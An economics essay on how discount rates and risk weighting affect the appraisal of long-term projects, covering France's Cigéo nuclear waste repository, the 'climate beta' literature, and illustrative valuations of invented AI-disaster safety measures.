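Cigéo is a planned repository in a layer of clay 500 metres below eastern France. Andra, the national agency for radioactive waste, wants to put 83,000 cubic metres of the most dangerous waste there. This is about 3 percent of the country's radioactive waste by volume, but the high-level part alone contains 95 percent of the radioactivity. Workers would fill the repository until about 2145 and then seal it, after which the clay would isolate the waste without anyone having to guard it.

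Andra has applied for a licence to build the repository. *Demande d'autorisation de création du projet Cigéo* (2025), by experts at the nuclear safety authority (ASNR), examines the repository's safety after closure. According to a Sénat report, the authority wants Andra to study several points further, including hydrogen and the risk of a nuclear chain reaction during operation.

The repository would cost 25.5 billion euros before discounting, most of it spent over the next century or so. The alternative is to keep the waste on the surface indefinitely and repackage it periodically, for about 100 million euros a year.

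Andra's own 2020 appraisal compared a stable society with a degraded one and used three levels of discount rates for each. The rates, listed in Butty (2022), *L'évaluation socioéconomique du projet de très long terme Cigéo*, are mostly about one percentage point lower for the degraded society. Surface storage was the better option if society stayed stable, the discount rate was high and the repository's insurance value was given little weight. Otherwise the repository was better.

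The government's independent reviewers included Gollier and Pommeret, who later co-wrote *Stress discounting* with a third economist. In *Contre-expertise de l'évaluation socioéconomique du projet de CIGÉO*, Bouttes, Gollier and colleagues (2021) objected that nobody can know which of the two societies will come about, so evaluating the project separately for each removes most of the effect of risk. They also found Andra's discount rates inconsistent with its growth rates. With a γ of 2, a fall in growth from 2 to 0.2 percent should lower the discount rate by 3.6 points, not one. They also criticized Andra for adding a somewhat arbitrary insurance value to make the repository come out ahead.

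The reviewers made two arguments for the repository. The prudential one is that growth may fail, which justifies a low discount rate for the future cost of surface storage. The insurance argument is that leaks from an abandoned store would harm people who were already poor. Cherbonnier and colleagues later put numbers on both. In their catastrophe, institutions can no longer look after a surface store, and leaks cause 150 million euros of damage to health and the environment each year, for ever. Present values are in billions of euros:

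| | Normal scenario | Catastrophe | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 10.2 | 51.7 | 12.0 |
| Surface storage, costs only | 4.2 | 95.1 | 8.2 |
| Surface storage, with damage | 4.2 | 242.2 | 14.6 |

The prudential argument raises the cost of surface storage from 4.2 to 8.2 billion, which is still less than the cost of the repository. The insurance argument adds another 6.4 billion, making surface storage more expensive than the repository.

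At a single discount rate of 4 percent, surface storage costs about 4.4 billion euros in all, against 10.2 billion for the repository. The surface storage total includes expected damage of 6.5 million euros a year (4.36 percent of 150 million), which has a present value of under 0.2 billion.

### What the verdict depends on

Cherbonnier and colleagues say that they have no estimate of the damage and that their figure of 150 million euros a year is an assumption. The repository is the better option only if the damage exceeds about 90 million a year. The 2022 draft used 50 million, but its other parameters already made the two options almost equal in cost, at 12.4 billion for the repository and 12.6 billion for surface storage before any damage. In the 2025 version, 50 million would not have been enough to favour the repository.

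The next table changes one assumption at a time. The first two rows are the paper's results, and the others follow from its formula. Amounts are in billions of euros.

| Assumption | Repository | Surface storage, with damage |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| The collapse comes after 20 years of 1.5% growth | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Damage of 50 million a year | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| No spending on the surface store after the collapse | 12.0 | 10.5 |
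| Consumption falls by 30% | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Growth of 0.5% after the collapse | 11.6 | 8.3 |

The fourth row concerns an inconsistency in the calculation. The damage occurs because society abandons the surface store, yet the paper also counts the cost of maintaining the store for ever. Some maintenance spending might continue while leaks occur, but counting both the damage and the maintenance in full is hard to justify. If the spending stops, the damage has to exceed about 185 million euros a year for the repository to be the better option.

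The size of the collapse matters as much. With everything else unchanged, consumption has to fall by at least 39 percent, and only ten of Barro's 60 disasters were that deep. The probability of collapse must be above 3 percent under the paper's assumptions about damage and spending, or above 12 percent if there is no damage.

Another problem is that the model has the collapse come at once, before anyone has built the repository. An impoverished society that cannot look after a surface store then has to spend more than a century digging, filling and sealing the repository. If it fails to finish, much of the waste stays on the surface. The repository protects people reliably only if the collapse comes after closure. But if the collapse came after 125 years of 2 percent growth, the damage would add only about half a billion euros to the expected cost of surface storage, even if it had grown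 in line with incomes. Concerned about a collapse before closure, the reviewers urged the government to start now and close the site as soon as possible.

The costs are also uncertain. In *Mémorandum évaluation économique et financière Cigéo*, Chateau considers the notion of a total cost over two centuries or more fragile and even misleading, because the project and the alternatives to it are so new.

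The calculation shows that whether France should build Cigéo depends on how likely a collapse is, how long it would last, and how much harm an abandoned store would do. Using a single discount rate hides these questions because it makes the damage too small to matter. The calculation doesn't establish that France should build Cigéo.

Stress discounting also has a theoretical limit. It values each scenario and each year separately and adds up the results, which is valid only if total welfare is a sum over scenarios and years. If aversion to risk and aversion to inequality over time have separate parameters, the value of an extra euro depends on the whole future people expect as well as on their consumption that year, so the simple average is no longer valid.

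Cherbonnier and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a single parameter. First, models with separate parameters can match market prices, but they then imply that people would pay implausible sums just to learn their future earlier. Their second reason is ethical. They think someone who did not know which life they would lead should dislike a gamble between rich and poor lives as much as a move from wealth to poverty within one life. A government that rejects this view needs a more complicated method.

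Finally, the formula takes the probability of a collapse as given, so it can be used to value a project that reduces the harm from a collapse, but not one that makes a collapse less likely. Barro took up the second kind of project in later work.

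## Climate mitigation: why an expected insurance turned out to have a positive beta

Climate mitigation, meaning cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, resembles the repository in that society pays now to prevent harm that may come a century or more later. The economists who first considered its beta expected it to work as insurance, because severe warming would make people poorer and each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided earlier would then benefit them most.

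Richard Howarth suggested in 2003 that the beta of mitigation was negative, but did not analyse the question in detail. In 2007 Weitzman stressed that the right discount rate for climate policy depends on how its benefits move with consumption. Economists were then arguing over the Stern Review, a British report that called for early action. Some discounted climate benefits at close to the risk-free rate, while others used the return on shares. Sandsmark and Vennemo built the first explicit model, also in 2007. They treated only the output lost to a given rise in temperature as uncertain, and found that mitigation had a negative beta. Weitzman's 2013 paper on discounting extended the argument to catastrophic warming.

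Sandsmark and Vennemo treated economic growth as certain. In 2011 William Nordhaus, who developed the climate-economy model DICE, let growth vary in a related model and found that the hottest futures were also richer on average. Bob Litterman explained in a 2013 article for the Cato Institute that if growth is low, emissions and climate damage will probably be low too. In that case mitigation, unlike insurance, brings the least benefit when people are poor.

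### Two channels with opposite signs

*The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) puts both arguments into one model. The climate beta is the beta of the benefit from avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide. In the model, emissions are proportional to output, and warming is proportional to all emissions so far. The share of output lost to warming rises with temperature to the power k. Most economists think k is above 1, meaning that each further degree does more harm than the last.

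Suppose first that only growth is uncertain, that k is 2, and that output turns out 10 percent higher than expected. Emissions and warming are then also 10 percent higher. An extra tonne destroys a 10 percent larger share of an output that is itself 10 percent larger, so avoiding that tonne is worth 21 percent more. Beta is therefore about 2. More generally, it is close to k as long as climate damage stays below about 5 percent of output.

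Now suppose that growth is certain but the harm from warming is not. People expect to lose 5 percent of output but lose 5.5 percent. Every avoided tonne is worth a tenth more than expected, while consumption is only about 0.5 percent lower, which gives a beta of −19. The general formula is −(1 − D)/D, where D is the share of output lost.

In this simple model, the climate beta is roughly an average of −19 and 2, weighted by how much each kind of uncertainty contributes to the variance of log consumption. With 5 percent damage and a k of 2, the beta is negative only if uncertainty about climate damage accounts for more than about a tenth of that variance. The yearly variance in the simulations by Dietz and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 32 percent for consumption a century ahead. For the beta to turn negative, the uncertainty about damage would then need a standard deviation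 of about 10 percent of consumption, twice the expected damage.

Larger damage does not easily make the overall beta negative, because the damage channel's beta moves closer to zero as losses grow. It is −4 at a loss of 20 percent of output and −1 at 50 percent, since each one percent increase in damage reduces consumption by more when losses are larger. The same two channels apply to AI safety measures, though their relative sizes may differ.

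### What the simulations found

Dietz and colleagues estimated the climate beta with a modified version of DICE. The model links a growing economy to a simple climate: production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces later output and investment. They varied ten inputs at once. Five concern the economy: the trend in productivity growth, shocks to that growth, population, the speed at which production becomes less carbon-intensive, and the price of clean technology. The others are the ocean's uptake of carbon, climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), two parameters for the harm from warming, and one for how that harm grows with income.

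The productivity shocks came from American and British data for 1820 to 2010. Climate sensitivity averaged 2.9 degrees, with a small chance of far higher values, and the damage function allowed for catastrophic losses at high temperatures. For each of 50,000 random combinations, the three economists removed one billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015 and recorded how much consumption rose in each later year. For each of those years, they then regressed the logarithm of this benefit on the logarithm of consumption, and the slope is that year's climate beta.

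| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Productivity shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Productivity shocks, climate sensitivity, harm from warming and its link to income | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The effect of economic growth makes beta positive. Productivity shocks alone give a beta just above 1, and of the other inputs, only climate sensitivity lowers it much when added on its own. The table assumes that governments do little to cut emissions. If they cut emissions in line with a 2-degree target, beta stays between 0.9 and 1 even after 2200, because uncertainty about the climate matters less when there is less carbon dioxide in the air. Mitigation therefore has more insurance value when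 governments do little of it, but its beta is positive even then.

These results support the beta of 1 that Quinet's commission had already assigned to avoided emissions in France.

The sign of the beta is more certain than its exact value. The simple theory gives a beta of 2 when k is 2, but DICE gives about 1. A likely reason is that in DICE each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat when the air already holds a lot of it, which roughly cancels the growing harm from each further degree. DICE also assumes that a given warming destroys a fixed share of output, so an economy twice as large loses twice as much, and this assumption alone gives a beta of 1.

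Richer countries may be better protected against climate change. Thomas Schelling conjectured that poor countries' best defence against it might be their own development. If the loss from a given warming did not grow with income at all, the growth channel in the simple model would give k − 1 instead of k. In DICE, the same change would probably bring beta close to zero, and uncertainty about the climate could then make it negative. Dietz and colleagues let the link with income vary, but centred it on damage proportional to income. They relied on one study based on another climate-economy model, and they call the evidence on this point very thin.

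### A higher discount rate on a larger benefit

A positive beta raises the discount rate, which on its own weakens the case for mitigation, but it also makes the expected benefit grow faster, as in the French companion formula. At any positive beta, uncertainty about growth raises the expected benefit further. This is because growth compounds, so a growth rate one point above the average raises the benefit by more than a rate one point below the average lowers it.

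Dietz and colleagues combine both effects. Let B₀ be what the benefit would be worth at today's income, and μ the average growth of log consumption. Then

expected benefit = B₀ × exp((βμ + ½β²σ²)t)

When benefits are discounted at r + β × γσ², a higher beta raises their present value if β is greater than γ − μ/σ². With average American growth (μ) of 2 percent and a standard deviation (σ) of 4 percent, this threshold is −10.5 for a γ of 2 and −2.5 for a γ of 10. Almost any project has a beta above both, so Dietz and colleagues conclude that mitigation is worth more because its beta is positive.

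The next table shows this for a benefit in 50 years that would be worth 100 euros at today's income. It uses the same growth figures and a risk-free rate of 3.68 percent, which follows from a γ of 2 and no impatience. Those figures imply a risk premium of 0.32 percent. The last two columns change only the premium, using larger values.

| Beta | Expected benefit | Present value, premium 0.32% | Present value, premium 2% | Present value, premium 5% |
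|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38 | 7 | 17 | 74 |
| 0 | 100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 283 | 38 | 17 | 4 |

At a risk premium of 0.32 percent, raising beta from zero to one nearly triples the expected benefit and adds only a third of a percentage point to the discount rate, so the present value more than doubles. At a premium of 2 percent, the two effects cancel. At 5 percent, insurance is worth far more, as the old intuition held. As a rule of thumb, a higher beta raises a project's value if the economy's growth rate exceeds the risk premium.

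This weakens the paper's conclusion. Dietz and colleagues report a premium of 0.2 percent from their simulations and about 5 percent from American markets, and they lean towards the market figure. But even a γ of 10 gives a premium of 1.6 percent in their formula. A premium of 5 percent would require a γ of about 31, at which point a higher beta would lower the value of mitigation. If shares have a beta of about 3, as Gollier assumes elsewhere, the market premium for a beta of one is nearer to 2 percent. At that premium, beta hardly affects the value of mitigation. The French formula combines a premium of 2 percent with growth of 1.15 percent, which is why the insurance project in the earlier French example kept its advantage after the correction for growth.

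The second finding still exposes a common error. Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, notes that analysts often calculate climate damage for a single growth path and then discount it at a rate that includes a risk premium. They count uncertainty about growth against mitigation but leave out its effect on the expected damage. If the beta is positive, their estimate of the social cost of carbon (the present value of the harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide) is too low. Prest finds this error in the 2023 version of DICE, which adds a premium of 3.6 percentage points, and finds no warning against it in the American government's draft guidance of that year. The only study Prest knows of that acknowledges the effect is the French supplement containing the companion formula for the growth of benefits.

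Prest also argues that the social cost of carbon rises with beta under almost any reasonable assumptions. The calculation uses GIVE, an American model with an average climate beta of 0.87, in which uncertainty about long-run growth does not average out over time. For a benefit in 2300, Prest puts the threshold at −1.27. But this figure includes the logarithm of today's consumption in dollars, so measuring consumption in thousands of dollars would change it. If one holds the benefit at today's income fixed, that term drops out and the threshold is 0.68. A benefit in 2300 is then worth only about a third as much with a beta of 0.87 as with a beta of zero. For a benefit in 2100, the higher beta still adds at least a quarter to the value if growth averages 1 percent or more. The finding is therefore more reliable for this century than for the distant future.

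### Why later studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether mitigation has a positive beta with whether uncertainty makes mitigation more valuable. Both can be true. In Prest's model, uncertainty about growth multiplies the present value of a benefit by exp(½(β − γ)²σ²t²), where σ is now the standard deviation of average growth up to year t. This factor is above one unless beta equals γ. In GIVE, it adds about 10 percent to the present value of a benefit in 2150 and a third to that of a benefit in 2300.

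Lemoine (2015), in *The Climate Risk Premium*, reaches a similar result in a model where warming slows economic growth. Uncertainty about the future makes all saving more attractive, including emission cuts. But richer people have more to lose from warming, which makes mitigation risky in the way Dietz and colleagues describe. The first effect outweighs the second if γ is above 1. In a 2016 draft, uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon from 222 to 300 dollars per tonne. Adding each source of uncertainty separately accounts for only 34 of those 78 dollars, because uncertainty about warming and uncertainty about its harm reinforce each other. In the published version, Lemoine (2021) puts the increase at more than 20 percent. Prest lists Lemoine among those who argue for a negative beta, but in the draft the benefits of mitigation are, on balance, larger when people are richer, as in DICE.

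Other studies reach different results because they treat different things as uncertain. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) looks at tipping points, after which warming does lasting harm of unknown size. Once the climate has tipped, that harm is the only random influence on output in the calculation, so the damage channel alone determines the beta. The social cost of carbon rises in proportion to the variance of the harm. This is a good reason to study tipping points, but it does not show that mitigation has a negative beta when growth is also uncertain.

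*The risk-adjusted carbon price* (van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, 2021) allows economic shocks to be correlated directly with shocks to temperature and damage. If γ is above 1, the best carbon price is lower when good economic news tends to coincide with more warming, and higher when unexpectedly large damage tends to coincide with poor returns on assets. These effects can therefore raise or lower the carbon price overall, depending on correlations that nobody has observed over a century.

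Beta also depends on the structure of the economy. *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition* (Zhou and van der Ploeg, 2024) divides production into a carbon-intensive sector and a green one, each with its own shocks, so beta depends on how easily one can replace the other. From about 2050 to 2150, decarbonisation makes total consumption less volatile and so works as implicit insurance, which a single-sector model cannot capture. But newer models can still produce a positive beta. *Explaining Greenium in a Macro-Finance Integrated Assessment Model* (Yang, 2025) finds that climate damage and consumption tend to rise together, which supports a high discount rate, even though shares in greener companies hedge against climate disasters.

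Finally, governments can adjust their policies as they learn more about the climate. Jensen and Traeger show in *Pricing Climate Risk* that uncertainty adds less to the value of mitigation today once one accounts for this. If the climate proves very sensitive, later governments can cut emissions faster and avoid some of the worst outcomes. Dietz and colleagues fix the path of emission controls in advance, so their simulations omit this response. Including it would probably weaken the damage channel and keep beta closer to 1 after 2100, as in their scenario with deep cuts.

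## AI safety measures when people survive the catastrophe

No government appears to have published an appraisal that values protection against an AI disaster. The nearest official document is the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which compares three ways of regulating AI in Britain over ten years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. Under the preferred option, existing regulators would have to take account of common principles for AI, with support from a central team. The present value of this option's monetised costs is 387 million pounds, compared with 36 million pounds for its monetised benefits.

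The 36 million is the extra profit the department expected AI companies to make because regulation would raise trust in AI and therefore demand for it. The department put no money value on the harm that regulation would prevent, and rated this benefit only as low, medium or high. It rated the preferred option medium and a central regulator with mandatory rules high, but the central regulator would cost 7.6 billion pounds and had only 57 million in monetised benefits. The department did make a rough estimate for one kind of harm, which it left out of the totals. If AI caused 1 percent of workplace discrimination in Britain and regulation prevented a tenth of that, the gain would be roughly 100 million pounds.

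At 3.5 percent, a benefit in the tenth year keeps 71 percent of its value, so adjusting the discount rate for beta would have made little difference. Including the prevented harm could have reversed the result. If an AI disaster would cost Britain 200 billion pounds in present value, or about 9 percent of annual GDP, the preferred option would break even if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 0.18 percentage points. The central regulator would have to lower it by a further 3.6 points to justify its extra cost.

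Phillips-Robins (2022) reported in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that no public regulatory assessment in the United States had tried to value controls on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Livermore attributes the general neglect of catastrophes in American cost-benefit analysis more to procedure than to method, since reviewers mostly react to rules that agencies have already proposed. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the European Union proposed changes to its AI rules without a comprehensive assessment of their effects. Among academics, Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters.

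The examples below therefore apply the French and Dutch rules to invented measures, with invented probabilities. No government has made or endorsed these calculations.

### A crash that leaves people poorer than today

Suppose a government pays for backup systems that keep electricity, payments and food distribution running without AI, and for ways to shut down malfunctioning AI systems. These measures yield 100 million euros 30 years from now, but only if AI has by then reduced consumption to 40 percent below today's level. The chance of this is 2 percent, so the expected benefit is 2 million euros.

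With a γ of 2, an extra euro after such a fall is worth 0.6^−2, or 2.78 times as much as a euro today. If society is not impatient, the measure is worth 2 million times 2.78, or about 5.6 million euros. A benefit 30 years away is worth almost three times its expected amount, which implies a discount rate of about −3.4 percent a year. This is the catastrophe part of a stress-discounting calculation, and the other part is zero because the measure yields nothing if there is no crash.

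| Method | Value today of the expected €2 million | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by consumption after the crash, γ = 2 | €5.6 million | −3.4% |
| The same, with the French committee's γ and impatience | €6.2 million | −3.8% |
| French formula, beta of −1 | €2.5 million | −0.8% |
| French formula, beta of 0 | €1.4 million | 1.2% |
| Dutch standard rate | €0.9 million | 2.8% |
| French default, beta of 1 | €0.8 million | 3.2% |

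With the French committee's values, in the second row, the measure is worth eight times as much as with the default rate. The French formula could produce the 5.6 million only with a beta of about −2.3, which no appraiser could estimate from past data.

If the measure costs 1 million euros today, it passes at the weighted value and fails at both official rates. To justify the spending, the chance of the crash has to be above 0.36 percent under the weighted calculation, above 2.3 percent at the Dutch standard rate, and above 2.6 percent at the French default rate. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI crash in 30 years well enough to tell 2.3 from 2.6 percent, but some officials might accept that it is above 0.36 percent and doubt that it is above 2 percent.

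The negative rate assumes that consumption ends up 40 percent below today's level, not 40 percent below what it would otherwise have been. If the economy grows for 30 years and then loses 40 percent, people may still be richer than they are now.

| Yearly growth before a 40% fall | Consumption after the fall (today = 100) | Value of the expected €2 million | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | €5.6 million | −3.4% |
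| 1.15% | 85 | €2.8 million | −1.1% |
| 2% | 109 | €1.7 million | 0.6% |
| 5% | 259 | €0.3 million | 6.4% |

Whatever the growth rate, the crash makes the benefit worth 2.78 times as much as it would be without one. This multiple is the benefit's insurance value. Growth does, however, lower the value of any later benefit. At France's assumed growth rate of 1.15 percent, the discount rate is still negative, and the measure is worth more than three times what the official rates give. If AI first produces three decades of growth at 5 percent, the official rates are too low and overstate the measure's value.

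Backup systems would probably also be useful in ordinary power cuts and software failures. An appraiser should value that benefit separately from the benefit in a catastrophe, because it arrives when most people are doing well. With growth of 1.15 percent and no crash, a euro of it in 30 years is worth about half a euro today. A single discount rate for the whole project would have to lie between the rates for the two benefits, and it would change whenever their proportions did.

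### Limiting the damage or preventing it

The factor of 2.78 applies to a small sum that reaches people after the crash. It is too high for a measure that prevents the crash, because such a measure spares people the whole loss, and each extra euro is worth less to them as their income rises.

Let consumption be 1 without a crash and 0.6 with one. With a γ of 2, well-being from consumption is proportional to −1/c. Raising consumption from 0.6 to 1 therefore increases well-being by 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67. Dividing this by the 0.4 of consumption saved gives a gain in well-being of 1.67 per euro.

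| Consumption restored | Average value of each euro |
|---|---|
| A very small amount, at 0.6 | 2.78 |
| From 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.38 |
| From 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.79 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.39 |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 1.11 |
| The whole fall, from 0.6 to 1 | 1.67 |

An appraiser who enters the whole avoided loss as a benefit in the catastrophe scenario and multiplies it by 2.78 will overstate the value of prevention by two thirds. The error grows with the size of the crash. If consumption falls to 0.3, a small benefit received afterwards has a weight of 11 per euro, but preventing the fall has an average weight of 3.3 per euro.

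Prevention can still be worth far more in total because it saves so much more money. In a country that consumes 500 billion euros a year, a 40 percent fall in consumption costs 200 billion a year. Lowering the chance of this fall from 2 to 1.9 percent saves an expected 200 million euros in year 30, which is worth 333 million today at a weight of 1.67. That is about 60 times the 5.6 million that the backup systems in the first example were worth, before counting any later years.

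Some measures, such as being able to shut down a malfunctioning system, may prevent a crash if operators act early but may only shorten it if they act late. The appraiser needs the change in probability and the lower weight to value an early shutdown, and the expected saving and the higher weight to value a late one.

### What it is worth to lower the probability

In *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, Barro (2013) worked out how much a society should spend each year to make a disaster less likely. His example is environmental collapse, but he notes that the same analysis could cover wars, depressions and epidemics.

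In the model, a disaster permanently lowers output by a fraction b. Its yearly probability is q, and the government can reduce q by spending a share τ of GDP every year. The strength of this effect is λ, so that

q = q₀ × exp(−λτ)

where q₀ is the probability if the government spends nothing. More spending means less consumption now but a smaller chance of losing part of all later consumption. If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount satisfies

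R − G = λq(1 − τ) × (E[(1 − b)^(1−γ)] − 1) / (γ − 1)

R is the expected return on a share in the whole economy, and G is the economy's expected growth. The right-hand side is the gain from spending a little more. If the loss is certain to be 40 percent and γ is 2, the last part of the right-hand side is 0.67, the same gain in well-being as before.

The discount rate here is the return on an average asset, even though the project is insurance, because the benefit already includes the extra value of avoiding poverty. An appraiser who used this formula and also lowered the discount rate for a negative beta would count the insurance value twice.

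Barro set γ at 3.3 and assumed a 1 percent chance of an environmental disaster each year. He based the sizes of possible disasters on 185 past falls in GDP per head in 40 countries. Each fall was at least 10 percent, and the average was 21 percent.

| Cut in the probability from the first 1% of GDP spent | Best spending, share of GDP | Yearly probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 8% or less | 0% | 1% |
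| 10% | 1.4% | 0.87% |
| 14% | 3.6% | 0.58% |
| 18% | 4.2% | 0.43% |
| 39% | 3.5% | 0.17% |
| 63% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

Spending first rises with effectiveness and then falls, because a very effective programme soon leaves little risk to remove. Society's gain, however, keeps growing with effectiveness. People would give up 2.4 percent of GDP today to be able to run the programme in the fourth row, and 6 percent for the one in the fifth.

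The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If the initial probability is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the best level of spending in the fourth row drops from 4.2 to 0.7 percent of GDP. No environmental disaster occurred in Barro's sample, but he shows that this is weak evidence about the probability. If countries were independent of each other, even a yearly probability of 0.1 percent would almost certainly have produced at least one disaster in 5,349 observations. But a global disaster hits many countries together, so the sample may amount to a single history of 142 years. At a probability of 1 percent a year, there is a 24 percent chance of seeing no disaster in 142 years. Barro also could not judge whether his assumption about effectiveness, a 10 percent cut for 1 percent of GDP, was about right, far too high or far too low.

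AI adds a further difficulty, since the systems that might cause a crash did not exist for most of those 142 years. The formula can still give the reduction in risk that would make a programme worthwhile. A 2 percent chance of a crash, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 0.067 percent a year. In France, the discount rate for an average project is 3.2 percent and its benefit grows by 1.6 percent a year, so R − G is 1.6 percent. With a γ of 2 and a permanent 40 percent loss, spending 0.1 percent of GDP a year, about 3 billion euros, is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly probability by at least 3.5 percent, from 0.067 to 0.065 percent. With Barro's figure of 4.2 percent for R − G, the cut would have to be 9 percent.

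That is a modest requirement if France could affect the risk at all. One country's spending may do little about a system that a company trains and runs abroad, whereas domestic backup systems work wherever the failure started. This is a reason to appraise the two kinds of measure separately, even within the same programme.

In Barro's model, whether a lower discount rate favours prevention depends on why the rate is low. If people are more patient, the best spending in the fourth row rises from 4.2 to 6.3 percent of GDP. If people mind risk less or disasters are smaller, the return on an average asset also falls, but prevention is worth less, so the best spending falls too.

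### Harm that arrives in a boom

The crash example assumes that AI harms people when they are poor, but AI may do its worst damage after it has made them rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the economist Charles Jones points out that an AI capable of raising living standards enormously is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. His models concern the risk of human extinction, but the same link matters for disasters that people survive.

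The link raises beta, as the growth channel does in the climate debate, while the harm itself lowers beta because it makes people poorer.

Suppose that AI has made consumption four times as large in 30 years, and that a safety measure then has a 2 percent chance of saving 100 million euros. With a γ of 2, each euro saved then is worth a sixteenth of a euro today. The expected saving of 2 million euros is therefore worth 125,000 euros today, which implies a discount rate of about 9 percent a year. The French default and the Dutch standard rate overvalue this measure by a factor of six or seven, about the same factor by which they undervalued the backup systems in the crash. Jones considers growth of 10 percent a year, which would make consumption some 20 times as large after 30 years and a euro then worth about a 400th of one today.

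But the amount saved is unlikely to stay at 100 million. If damage grows in proportion to consumption, the measure saves 400 million, and its value rises from 125,000 to 500,000 euros. If a richer society also relies more on AI, so that an accident destroys a larger share of what it has, the saving may grow with the square of consumption. The measure then saves 1.6 billion and is worth the full 2 million, as if there were no discounting. As with climate mitigation, a high beta raises both the discount rate and the benefit, and in this example the two effects cancel when beta equals γ.

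A government does not know whether an AI disaster would come in a crash or a boom, but it can combine the two cases by asking what share of the expected benefit, in euros, arrives in each. A euro in the crash has a weight of 2.78 and one in the boom a weight of 0.06. The French default rate gives every euro in year 30 a weight of 0.39, and the Dutch standard rate 0.44. The French rate is right if 12 percent of the expected benefit arrives in the crash, and the Dutch rate if 14 percent does. If the share is larger, the official rates undervalue the measure. Even if the boom made people infinitely rich, these thresholds would rise only to 14 and 16 percent.

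A small chance of serious poverty can thus outweigh a much larger chance of harm amid plenty, but only if people end up poor by today's standards. If consumption has quadrupled, it must fall by 85 percent to end up 40 percent below today's level, and the largest fall in Barro's sample was 74 percent. A 40 percent fall after a fourfold boom leaves people with 2.4 times what they have now, and with a γ of 2, the loss of well-being is a quarter of what the same percentage fall would cause today. The crash example therefore best fits a disaster that AI causes before it has brought much growth, or a society that has come to depend on AI so completely that production nearly stops without it.

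The formula may also understate the harm of a fall from great wealth, because it counts only the level of consumption. Models in which people get used to their standard of living would give more weight to harm during a boom.

Deaths change the result more than habits do. In Jones's version with a γ of 2, a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth about six times that consumption. Well-being per year is proportional to 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It is 5.3 in the crash, 6 today and 6.75 when consumption is four times today's level, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Extra consumption therefore adds little to a rich person's well-being, while death removes all of it. Saving a year of life in the boom is worth slightly more than saving one today, and more than saving one in the crash.

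In this model, the euro value of a year of life rises roughly with the square of consumption, so its beta is near 2. An appraiser who lets it rise only in line with income, as the Norwegian committee wanted, would give a year of life in the boom a weight of 1.5 instead of 6.75. For safety measures that mainly protect lives, how fast this value rises matters more than whether the disaster comes in good times or bad. The boom lowers the value of protecting property and income but hardly affects the value of protecting people.

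### Whose consumption counts

The analysis so far assumes that everyone's consumption rises and falls together. Jones observes that poor people would accept more danger in exchange for growth than people who are already comfortable. But the poor may not benefit from that growth. If AI replaces most workers and its owners keep the gains, total consumption can rise sharply while most households become worse off.

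*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this case. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents produced the model, proofs and text, apart from a preface, most of an appendix and a few corrections. Chen reports in the preface that Proposition 3, about households that block AI development because they cannot insure against losing from it, is incorrect as written. It holds only if one ignores the risk of extinction. The calculations below do not use it.

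In Chen's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the households' share, leaving them with 75 percent of what they had (0.5 × 1.5). Households cannot protect themselves by buying into the winning companies, because founders and early investors hold many of the shares and some of the companies do not exist yet. But they can buy listed AI stocks, and they are willing to pay a high price for them because these stocks pay more when AI displaces workers. If the advance has a 1 percent chance each year and there is no risk of extinction, AI stocks in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times.

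The value of an extra euro from a public project depends on how much the people who receive it consume. The next table applies this to a measure that pays 100 million euros in 30 years if the advance has happened, which again has a probability of 2 percent. It uses a γ of 2 instead of Chen's 4 and assumes that nothing else changes consumption. Households start with 70 percent of the total, as in Chen's example of government transfers.

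| Consumption used for the weight | Change in consumption | Value of the expected €2 million | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole economy | +50% | €0.9 million | 2.7% |
| Households | −25% | €3.6 million | −1.9% |
| AI owners | +225% | €0.2 million | 7.9% |
| Households, after a 30% tax on AI owners | +11% | €1.6 million | 0.7% |

An appraiser who looks at the whole economy gets almost the Dutch standard rate and sees no reason to adjust it. If the money goes to the households that lost, the rate should be negative and the measure is worth four times as much, or 16 times with Chen's γ of 4. The table doesn't account for the owners probably being richer to begin with, because each weight compares a group with its own earlier position.

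The French system would systematically misjudge this case because it measures beta against GDP per head, which rises in Chen's scenario. Retraining or income support for displaced workers would be most useful when GDP is unexpectedly high, so it would have a positive beta and a higher discount rate, even though it reaches people when they are poor. Better GDP data would not correct this error. The Dutch standard rate could have the same problem, because it starts from the return on total household wealth, and a few owners could also hold most of that wealth.

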